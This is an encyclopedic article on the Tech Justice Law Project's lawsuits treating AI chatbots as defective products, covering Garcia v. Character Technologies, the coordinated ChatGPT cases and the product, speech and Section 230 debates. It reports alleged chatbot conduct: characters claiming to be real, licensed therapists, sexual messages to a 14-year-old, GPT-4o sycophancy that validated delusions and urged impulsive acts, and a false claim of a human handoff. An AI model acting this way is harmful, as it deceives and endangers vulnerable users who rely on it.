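# The Tech Justice Law Project's theory of AI chatbots as defective products

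## The organisation, its lawsuits and the law of defective products

The Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP) is an American advocacy organisation that sues technology companies. Much of its work since 2024 concerns chatbots. It argues that a chatbot is a product in the same sense as a car or a power tool, so its maker owes compensation for injuries caused by a defective design or the lack of a warning that users needed, even if nobody can show that the maker was careless. TJLP's lawyers first brought this theory to court in October 2024, in a suit over the death of a Florida boy who had used the app Character.AI. Most of their chatbot cases since then concern OpenAI's ChatGPT.

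Meetali Jain, a human rights and constitutional lawyer, founded TJLP in 2023 and still directs it. According to TJLP's *Meet Our Team*, she began her career representing post-9/11 detainees, including some at Guantanamo Bay. The organisation now calls itself Tech Justice Law, though some of its 2026 announcements use the old name.

TJLP usually sues with partners, most often the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to bring product liability claims against social media companies. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that works on the incentives behind technology, gave expert advice on the first chatbot suit, as TJLP announced in *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*. Bigger trial firms have joined particular cases.

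TJLP's *Ensuring AI Safety* states the premise behind these suits, which is that conduct that would be illegal, exploitative or dangerous in a human being "should not be immunized simply because the harm is mediated through software". On this view, a company whose program sends sexual messages to a 14-year-old should face liability, just as an adult who sent them would. The premise compares the chatbot with a human wrongdoer, which does not quite match the legal theory. In a strict liability case, the jury treats the chatbot as an object and decides whether it was defective, regardless of whether anyone was at fault. TJLP pleads fault-based claims alongside strict liability claims.

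### Strict liability and the tests for a defective design

For most of the nineteenth century, American courts generally let an injured person sue the maker of a faulty product only if the two had a contract, and shoppers normally had a contract with the shop instead. New York's highest court dropped that rule for negligence claims in 1916, in a case about a Buick with a bad wheel, and other states followed. The injured person still had to prove that the maker had been careless, which often meant working out what had gone wrong inside the maker's factory.

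In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the California Supreme Court upheld an award to a waitress injured when a soda bottle burst in her hand. The majority relied on negligence, but Justice Roger Traynor would have held the bottler liable whether or not it was negligent. He reasoned that mass production had cut the old link between maker and buyer, and that buyers no longer had the means or skill to inspect what they bought. In his view, the maker was better placed to prevent the hazard. It could also insure against the remaining injuries and spread the cost over everyone who bought the product, whereas bearing that cost alone might ruin a victim.

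Nineteen years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), Traynor, writing for a unanimous court, made the rule California law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers that publishes summaries of US common law, set out a similar rule in section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). Restatements do not bind courts, but most state courts adopted section 402A, including Florida's Supreme Court in 1976.

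Under section 402A, a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user owes compensation for the physical harm that results, provided the product reaches the user without substantial change. The seller is liable even if it took "all possible care", and even if the victim bought nothing from it. The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The limit to physical harm may be a problem for some chatbot plaintiffs, since several allege delusions and distress but little or no bodily injury.

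Lawyers sort product defects into three kinds. An electric kettle that leaves the factory with a cracked handle has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from the maker's design. If every kettle in the line has a handle that works loose when hot, that is a design defect. If the lid vents steam where users would not expect it, and the maker did not tell them, the claim is failure to warn. TJLP pleads design defects and failures to warn, and no one in these cases argues that a particular user received a faulty copy of ChatGPT.

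Courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, which grew out of the commentary to section 402A, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Jurors can apply this test from their own experience, and the plaintiff need not propose a better design. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and the jury usually decides this by comparing the design with a feasible safer one. The jury considers how severe and likely the harm was, what the safer design would have cost, and what users would have lost with that design.

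States differ over which test applies. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs use either. Under the risk-utility test, it placed an unusual burden on makers, who must prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the consumer expectations test to cases in which everyday experience gives users a sense of how safe the product should be. Florida's Supreme Court reaffirmed the consumer expectations test in 2015. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 instead requires most plaintiffs with a design claim to show a reasonable alternative design. Ordinary people may not have settled expectations about the safety of a chatbot, and the California cases could depend on whether they do.

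Negligence, a different claim, requires that the defendant owed someone a duty of care and harmed them by failing to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947: a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. The risk-utility test involves much the same weighing, and critics have long complained that it brings negligence back under another name. But the jury in a negligence case examines what the company did, given what it knew or should have known, while the jury in a strict liability case examines the product. If a chatbot company ran every safety test that its competitors ran, that is good evidence against a negligence claim but carries much less weight against a claim that the design was defective. The two kinds of claim are more alike for warnings, because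 California holds a maker strictly liable only for failing to warn of risks that it knew about or that the best science of the time could have revealed.

The strict liability rules apply only if the chatbot is a product. A patient injured when a scalpel snaps can sue its maker without proving carelessness, but a patient injured by a slip of the surgeon's hand must prove it, because surgery is a service. OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If judges agree, the plaintiffs must rely on negligence and their other claims. A ruling that a chatbot's output is protected speech could defeat all their claims, including negligence and consumer protection, because the First Amendment limits awards of damages as well as statutes.

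### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* on 22 October 2024 in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. Their client, Megan Garcia, is the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of chatting with AI characters on the app Character.AI. In its account of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, TJLP alleges that characters sent him romantic messages and that no meaningful safeguard took effect when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Garcia sued the developer, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she accuses of helping to develop and finance the product. TJLP calls it the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway denied most of the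 defendants' motion to dismiss. She let the product liability claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. On 7 January 2026 the parties reported a settlement in principle on undisclosed terms.

A motion to dismiss is a request to end a case early, and the judge decides it on the assumption that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Judge Conway therefore made no finding about what the chatbot did to Sewell or whether its design was defective. She decided only that the law might give Garcia a remedy if her account was right. Lawyers can cite the order in other cases, but no other court has to follow a trial judge's ruling. An appeal court's ruling would have bound the trial courts below it, but the settlement ended the case before an appeal court could rule or a jury could hear the evidence.

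### The suits against OpenAI

TJLP began suing OpenAI well before *Garcia* settled. On 26 August 2025 it joined the law firm Edelson in filing *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco for the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. By that November TJLP had left the case and Edelson alone represented the family. On 6 November 2025 TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more suits in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Relatives of people who died brought four of them: *Shamblin*, *Fox*, *Lacey* and *Enneking*. The Lanier Law Firm is also counsel in *Shamblin*. The plaintiffs in the other three, *Madden*, *Brooks* and *Irwin*, allege that ChatGPT caused them to suffer delusions. All eight cases, including *Raine*, concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and harm that arose in or after April 2025.

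California allows one judge to manage related cases from different counties, so that lawyers need not question the same witnesses or argue the same objection repeatedly. TJLP's seven sets of plaintiffs asked for this on 14 November 2025, and OpenAI supported them. The Raines objected, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in another case that Edelson brought. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put twelve cases into Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. The proceeding is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but the title is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. Coordination does not merge the cases, which may still go to separate trials.

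TJLP was counsel in seven of the original twelve cases, and Edelson was counsel in *Raine* and *First County Bank*. Judge Murphy did not list the lawyers for the remaining three, *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*, and TJLP's part in them, if any, is unclear. Some litigation continues outside the proceeding. A federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss a suit related to *First County Bank* even though similar claims were pending in state court, as The Answer San Diego reported in *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

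In their petition for coordination, TJLP and the Social Media Victims Law Center estimated that preparing eight cases for trial would require sworn testimony from at least 20 corporate staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* warns that the petition is a partisan document, but both sides wanted coordination. By August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge, and he appointed four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft was also a defendant by then. On 1 December The San Francisco Focal put the total at 33 suits.

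TJLP brought more suits in 2026. The parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose filed *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* on 12 May. They allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed advice on drug use, according to the Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). On 11 June TJLP announced a suit by the mother of a ChatGPT user, with the Social Media Victims Law Center and the firm Susman Godfrey as co-counsel. On 1 July it announced another on behalf of Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt.

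A larger batch followed on 14 October, when TJLP (2026) announced three suits. It brought *Habib* with the Social Media Victims Law Center, over the suicide of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, and *Hill* and *Works* with the firm McKool Smith, for two people who allege that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count a fourth, *Gates*, filed the same day. *Gates* may be the case described in a separate TJLP release of 26 October, about a husband who blames ChatGPT for his wife's delusions and her attempt to murder him.

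Bernard and Hendrix count a dozen earlier TJLP complaints against OpenAI, so the October suits bring the total to about sixteen. Even if all of them go before Judge Schulman, TJLP will have brought only about half of the coordinated cases. Other lawyers brought the rest, and they may not share TJLP's theory in every detail.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed in their own courts on 14 October, the day of TJLP's latest filings. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge in the eight October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, a charge that does not depend on calling ChatGPT a defective product. TJLP issued a statement supporting the eight states.

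Judge Schulman does not appear to have set a trial date for any of the coordinated cases by early December 2026.

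## Whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech

TJLP's argument that a chatbot is a product starts from how companies make and sell chatbots. Judge Conway's *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises Megan Garcia's allegations that Character Technologies built one app and offered it to everyone through the Apple and Google stores, where users had downloaded it more than ten million times by November 2024. Garcia also alleges that the company sold a premium version for $9.99 a month, and that the app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Users cannot inspect such an app, just as a waitress cannot inspect a soda bottle, so Traynor's reasons for strict liability seem to apply to both.

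TJLP argues that its clients are suing over the app's design, not the ideas in its messages. Garcia's lawyers criticised the defendants' "all or nothing" approach, arguing that an app can have some features of a service and still have many features of a product. TJLP also argues that Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for content provided by others, does not protect a chatbot company, because the company's own system writes the messages.

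The companies reply that software is a service. Courts have typically seen it that way, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A ChatGPT user gets access to a program that runs on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can change that program at any time.

Chatbot companies can also cite a line of cases about games and books. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a mother blamed Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide, and a federal appeal court declined to extend strict liability to words and pictures. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), another mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product, because the alleged harm came from its expressive ideas. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), families blamed games, films and internet material for a school shooting, and an appeal court held that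 the ideas in them were not products either.

Tone writes for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026), Tone relies most on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 appeals court ruling. Two people in that case ate mushrooms that a guidebook had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. The court held that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas are not, because "products liability law is geared to the tangible world". Tone adds that readers can weigh an idea and reject it, whereas a driver cannot override a sticking accelerator.

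*Winter* is less one-sided than this suggests. Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the *Winter* judges accepted those rulings because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass. They suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. Tone's point about readers is also weaker for a 14-year-old or a delusional adult. Tone supports it with a 1959 Pennsylvania case about a man who drowned after another man taunted him into jumping into a trench, but that court was speaking of an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties".

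Some plaintiffs prefer to call the chatbot a service. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in March 2026, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame*, the complaint treats OpenAI as a service provider with professional obligations.

### Judge Conway's ruling on the product question

Florida follows section 402A, which does not define "product". The section's commentary lists tangible things such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as tangible personal property, but adds that electricity and some other things count if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. In new kinds of cases, Florida's Supreme Court considers the purpose of strict liability and what other states have done. On that basis, it has extended strict liability to protect injured bystanders and to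 cover companies that lease out defective goods.

Judge Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, but found that courts were split over whether online platforms are products. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California trial court called Facebook "more akin to a service", though it did not consider whether the site's recommendation algorithms might be products. Later that year, the federal court overseeing the nationwide social media addiction litigation examined the platforms' functions separately. It found that the alleged defects in those functions were comparable to defects in tangible goods and could support product liability claims.

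A ruling that Judge Conway did not discuss may matter more to TJLP's California cases. In October 2023 Judge Carolyn Kuhl, handling the parallel social media suits in California's state courts, dismissed the strict liability claims because the platforms were not tangible products, but let the negligence claims continue. Judge Schulman does not have to follow her ruling, but he sits in the same court system and faces much the same question.

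The closest Florida precedent was *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). A Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who alleged that the app's design had distracted the driver. A state trial judge ruled that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from ideas expressed in it. The comparison with *Garcia* is imperfect because an app can distract a driver whatever words it displays, whereas the alleged harm to Sewell came through what the characters wrote to him.

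Judge Conway nonetheless adopted the same distinction. Taking Garcia's allegations as true, she held that Character.AI is a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions it conveys. On the day of the ruling, TJLP's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) announced that the company's language model "is a product", leaving out the limit to claims about defects. Others have read the order more narrowly than its words allow. *The Listener's First Amendment* says it treats the app as a product without holding that it is one, and Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open.

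Treating Character.AI as a product also allowed Garcia to sue Google. Garcia alleged that the model inside Character.AI originated at Google and could not have run without Google's hardware. Judge Conway held that this was enough to sue Google as the maker of a defective component. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, worries that any company that supplies a model to other developers could now be strictly liable for what those developers build. His worry may go too far, because under the Florida rule the supplier is liable only if its component was itself defective or if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product.

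### The line between design and content

Garcia's complaint covered both the app and what the characters wrote, and Judge Conway sorted examples into two groups. The last column of this table shows whether someone could describe the defect without judging the words of any message, a check that she did not use.

| Allegation in *Garcia* | Judge Conway's sorting | Can one describe the defect without judging any words? |
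|---|---|---|
| The app does not confirm users' ages | Design | Yes |
| The app lacks reporting tools | Design | Yes |
| Users cannot exclude indecent content | Design | Partly, since someone must decide what is indecent |
| Characters have human mannerisms | Design | Partly: typing signals are not words, but "Uhm" and "Heh" are |
| Characters took part in sexual dialogue | Content | No |
| Characters made remarks about suicide | Content | No |

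The line between design and content is clearest for age checks and reporting tools, but even a missing age check would not have harmed Sewell if the characters had talked to him only about homework. Judge Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Another court reasoned the opposite way when a family sued Netflix over a series that depicted a teenager's suicide. The family blamed Netflix's recommendation algorithm, but, as Tone recounts, the court answered that "without the content, there would be no claim". Both statements can be true of the same case, because the harm required both the design and the content. Neither statement is therefore a reason to treat design or content alone as the real basis of the claim.

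Judge Conway's distinction is hardest to apply when the alleged defect appears only in the chatbot's words, as with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and validate whatever the user says. A person can identify sycophancy only by reading the conversation and deciding that ChatGPT should have disagreed. Several of TJLP's suits against OpenAI depend on allegations of this kind, and many of the plaintiffs or victims were adults, whom an age check would not have kept out. The distinction therefore seems to suit *Garcia* better than the later cases.

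TJLP's best answer is to distinguish a model's tendencies from its individual statements. If OpenAI trained a model in a way that makes it agree too readily, it will do so in conversations about medicine, marriage and mathematics alike, and a jury can assess the training without condemning any one opinion. Tone argues against liability on the ground that a developer cannot review each output before a user reads it. That fact also helps TJLP, because it makes the design the main thing the developer controls. But a newspaper's editorial line is also a tendency, and few people would call it a design defect. To distinguish the two cases, TJLP has to show that nobody at OpenAI was expressing anything through the model's tendency to agree, so it still has to address the question of speech.

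Plaintiffs may also have trouble connecting a harmful message to a particular decision by the developer. According to a May 2026 article in the National Law Review, developers may argue that an expert could not trace specific outputs to any line of programming. That would be a problem for a plaintiff who had to identify the faulty part, but less so for one who could show that the model repeatedly behaves this way and that a different training method reduces the behavior.

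Goldman rejects the distinction. He argues that nobody can discuss defects in an app without discussing what the app does, that app design is the developer's expression, and that intangible things are never products. Electricity is a difficult case for the last claim, though a defender could reply that electricity, unlike words, injures people physically. Goldman also argued that an app without age checks cannot be defective, because the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring them online. The Supreme Court weakened that objection in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

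Some judges have disagreed with Goldman about whether design is expression. According to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, a court that ruled against Meta separated liability for a platform's content from liability for its design features, and found that the Supreme Court had never decided whether the First Amendment bars liability for design. Design and content are harder to separate for a chatbot, because the company's design decisions produce the content, whereas a social media company can argue that other people wrote it.

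Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, has made one of the fuller scholarly arguments for applying product law to AI. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), she models her approach on medical device regulation. She argues that product law can handle systems that change after release, and that lawsuits reveal information about harm that regulators would otherwise lack. Her first point is a good answer to the objection that software changes too often to be a product. Her model is less useful to TJLP on the question of speech, because a medical device that misreads a scan raises few First Amendment questions.

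### Whether chatbot output is speech

The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the chatbot's users have a right to receive its output, and that the company could assert this right for them. They did not claim that the chatbot itself had rights. Litigants normally cannot assert other people's rights, but courts relax this rule for sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge a law that barred young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer. Judge Conway treated Character Technologies like the vendor and held that it could assert its users' rights.

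The company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared Character.AI's characters with the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Conway replied that the comparison depended on how the two were alike. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and similar devices. She found that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

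Judge Conway took guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett reasoned that when a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their expressive choice. She asked whether the same is true if the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool decides what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to this second example "at this stage of the litigation", and said she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech.

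The judge declined to rule for the defendants but left them free to try again with evidence. TJLP has described this as a decision for Garcia. It said in a statement that day that the outputs "lack the human intention required for expression", and it says on its case page that the judge "correctly concluded" as much at the motion to dismiss stage. She did not conclude that, and she agreed with the defendants that the intent requirement Garcia's lawyers proposed comes from a test for conduct, such as flag burning, and not for words. But she did say that speech must be expressive, and Barrett's example depends on whether a human being made the choice, so TJLP's reading is a fair account of where her reasoning might lead.

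FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* dismisses her analysis as "cursory". Goldman is more critical, writing that stringing words together is "literally the definition" of speech, that the only question the judge could reasonably have asked was who the speaker was, and that Barrett's remarks are not law. But he is also uneasy about the defence's approach. He says that the defendants, by relying on listeners' rights, avoided saying whether they were publishing anything, and that the listener in this case was a boy allegedly addicted to what he received.

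The academic debate predates the ruling. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, argues that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, partly because of the developers' own rights and partly because users have rights to read it and to speak with its help. Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) answers that nobody is communicating when a model produces text, because the system can produce almost any sentence and its developer does not know which one will come out.

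Salib's argument fits a chatbot's reply to a lonely teenager quite well, but less well where developers deliberately train a model to take or avoid certain positions. It also has to account for the interests of people who read a chatbot's output. A speech-rights advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warns that, without protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders.

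Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar who also thinks the output is protected, writes in AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that protection would probably defeat most injury claims unless the plaintiff could prove unlawful incitement. The standard may be somewhat lower, since Tone, who opposes most of these suits, acknowledges that courts have allowed claims over a "gun for hire" advertisement and a manual for contract killers. Tone also accepts that the First Amendment may offer less protection when a suit concerns what an AI system does, such as breaking into a computer, rather than what it says.

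### Section 230

Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that comes from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the user is the provider. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the law, does not think it protects AI companies, whose chatbots produce the content themselves.

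The companies' best reply is that a chatbot only remixes text that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* counters with Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has come across before. If rearranging words were enough for immunity, nobody would count as the author of anything.

TJLP has a second argument against Section 230 immunity, because some courts do not apply the statute to claims about design even when users supply the content. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* describes one such ruling, on claims that Instagram's features injure children. Judge Conway's order does not address Section 230.

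TJLP's positions on Section 230 and on speech are in tension. It argues that the company creates the output, to avoid Section 230, and that the output expresses nothing the company intended, to avoid the First Amendment. The two can be reconciled, since a company can be responsible for a text that none of its staff meant to write, but judges may be reluctant to accept both. The companies have the reverse problem, because claiming the output as their own speech to gain First Amendment protection weakens any argument under Section 230 that somebody else provided it.

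### Rulings since *Garcia*

Character Technologies asked for permission to file an immediate appeal. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported the request, but Judge Conway denied it on 15 July 2025, according to the National Law Review. The case settled six months later.

No court appears to have decided since then whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech. On 13 April 2026, Judge Seeborg let *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the federal suit related to *First County Bank*, go ahead, but the issue was how far it overlapped with the state case. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) explains that the state case concerns a man's killing of his mother and the federal case concerns his own suicide. Judge Seeborg reasoned that a failure to warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI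 may have known different things about self-harm and about violence towards others. He did not decide whether either set of claims is sound.

Judge Schulman does not appear to have ruled on a demurrer, California's equivalent of a motion to dismiss, in the coordinated proceeding. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that the group of about two dozen suits could grow to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). A ruling there that chatbots are not products would affect far more people than the order in *Garcia* did.

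A woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her, and in April 2026 another San Francisco judge, Harold Kahn, ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). If users have a right to receive a chatbot's output, an order of this kind restricts it, although OpenAI had already suspended this account.

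The First Amendment defence has come up again in Florida, where the widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known of the gunman's plans. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she argued in response that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

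## The design features called defective and the warnings said to be missing

A plaintiff who calls a design defective has to identify which part of it made the product dangerous. Megan Garcia's original complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) begins with the features that make Character.AI's characters seem human. The characters stutter, write sounds such as "Uhm" and "Heh", and display the dots that messaging apps show while a friend is typing, although the software does not pause to think. Garcia alleges that these features do little for users and exploit the ELIZA effect. That effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, is people's readiness to see a mind behind a conversational program. According to Garcia, users who feel that someone is there stay longer and confide more, which gives the company training data and leaves children dependent on a companion that cannot look after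 them.

Many characters also insist that they are real people. When a tester working for Garcia posed as a 13-year-old and asked a character called "Mental Health Helper" whether it was a real doctor, it replied that it was a real person and not a bot. Garcia alleges that Sewell used at least two therapist characters, and that one that claimed to be licensed had logged 27.4 million chats by August 2024. She alleges that the characters harmed him partly by omission, since a real therapist could have recognised his symptoms and perhaps reported them. Sewell saw a human therapist five times in late 2023, but the therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

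Garcia also objects to the features that let a 14-year-old use the app. She alleges that the company did nothing to keep children out, and that characters sent Sewell sexual messages even though he had mentioned his age in chats. The app's 12+ rating in Apple's store allegedly persuaded parents that it was safe and let it past some parental controls. The company raised the rating to 17+ around July 2024, about five months after Sewell died.

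Her proposed alternatives include limiting the app to adults, adding parental controls and reporting tools, and removing the human-like features. She also suggests charging every user the subscription fee as a rough age check. That would probably not have kept Sewell out, because by her account he was already paying the $9.99 monthly fee with a card meant for school snacks.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4o

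The complaints against OpenAI concern a general-purpose assistant and focus on how it treats people who mostly know that it is software. *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, set the pattern. Tyson & Mendes, a law firm, lists the features challenged in the suit: sycophancy, a memory that stores personal details, human-like empathy, a push to keep conversations going, and constant availability. The Raines allege that OpenAI designed these features to foster dependence, and that ChatGPT displaced the people around their son. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states suing OpenAI make similar allegations about sycophancy and imitated emotion.

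Sycophancy allegedly causes harm when a chatbot approvingly repeats the views of a user who is in despair or becoming delusional, and the user grows surer of them. Memory could make this worse by carrying a false belief into a new conversation, where it might otherwise have lapsed.

OpenAI has conceded part of this. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This is good evidence that training choices can produce the behaviour. But OpenAI released the update about two weeks after Adam Raine died, so his parents must show that earlier versions had the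 same fault.

The complaints also fault ChatGPT for continuing conversations during a crisis. By the Raines' count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, while OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 messages for self-harm. They allege that the company's systems detected the danger and let the exchange continue, which they call "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also argue that since OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material, it could have blocked these conversations too.

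The comparison with copyright is limited, because a user who cannot get song lyrics loses very little, whereas a suicidal user whose chatbot abruptly stops replying may be left with nobody to talk to. The Raines want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI has instead had ChatGPT refer the user to a helpline and keep talking. A jury could reasonably find either design safer.

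Two narrower allegations are harder to defend against. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones. Nobody would choose that property, and it affects the heaviest users most. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the parents in *Shamblin* allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing their son over to a human when no human was there. It is hard to see how such a false message could benefit users.

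### One feature under both tests

If a therapist character tells a 14-year-old that it is human, a jury applying the consumer expectations test would consider what ordinary users and parents thought they were getting. A parent who saw the 12+ rating would probably expect a fantasy game, and would not expect a program to claim a clinician's licence. A teenager might take that claim as part of the fiction, and Character.AI displayed a reminder that everything characters say is made up. Garcia objects that the reminder was in small type and that the characters contradicted it.

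The test concerns safety, however, so surprise at a lie is not enough to meet it. Garcia would have had to persuade the jury that people expect such an app not to draw a child into harmful dependence. That seems a fair expectation of anything offered to 12-year-olds, and jurors don't need to know about language models to hold it.

Florida law favoured Garcia on this point. When the state's Supreme Court reaffirmed the consumer expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), it refused to make plaintiffs prove a reasonable alternative design, though either side may offer evidence about one. In 2020 a Florida appeal court approved the risk-utility test for a complex surgical device, reasoning that ordinary consumers never encounter such a device. Chatbots differ because millions of ordinary consumers use them.

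To use the same test in California, TJLP must show that people know from everyday experience how safe a chatbot should be. Its amended *Brooks* complaint (2025) offers some evidence of this. It describes a man who had used ChatGPT as a work tool for about two years before it allegedly changed "without warning". Someone with that much experience has a definite idea of how the product behaves. But the jury must decide what an ordinary user would expect, and one man's experience does not settle that.

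Under the risk-utility test, the safer design for the therapist character would drop the role whenever a user sincerely asks whether it is human, as Garcia proposes. Users would lose little. The change might spoil a scene for fans of role-play, but nobody has a legitimate use for a false claim to be a licensed therapist. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable user might be misled, which suggests that legislators thought such a design workable. The case against hesitation sounds is weaker, because realism is much of what users come for and one "Uhm" adds little danger by itself.

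Garcia claims that safer designs would come with a "negligible, if any, increase in production cost", and supports this with examples instead of figures. The company already had a filter, which intervened eight times during a test of less than an hour, although abusive messages still got through. The company also changed its age rating when it chose to. Garcia also says that developers can add or remove every feature on her list, and she cites federal guidance on AI risk and another developer's support for outside testing. *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024), a Texas suit TJLP helped bring over two other children, repeats the claim about cost almost word for word.

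These examples show that changes were possible, but not whether they would have worked or what they would have cost. Garcia also alleges that the company thought effective safety measures too expensive. The two allegations are consistent if the expense was lost users. She alleges that the app cost $30 million a month to run and had about 139,000 subscribers, who would have paid less than $1.4 million a month in total. A company in that position depends on growth and users' data, so a less absorbing product could cost it a great deal even if the new code cost almost nothing. She argues that the human-like features exist only for the company's benefit. If a jury agreed, it would have little reason to count the lost growth in the design's favour.

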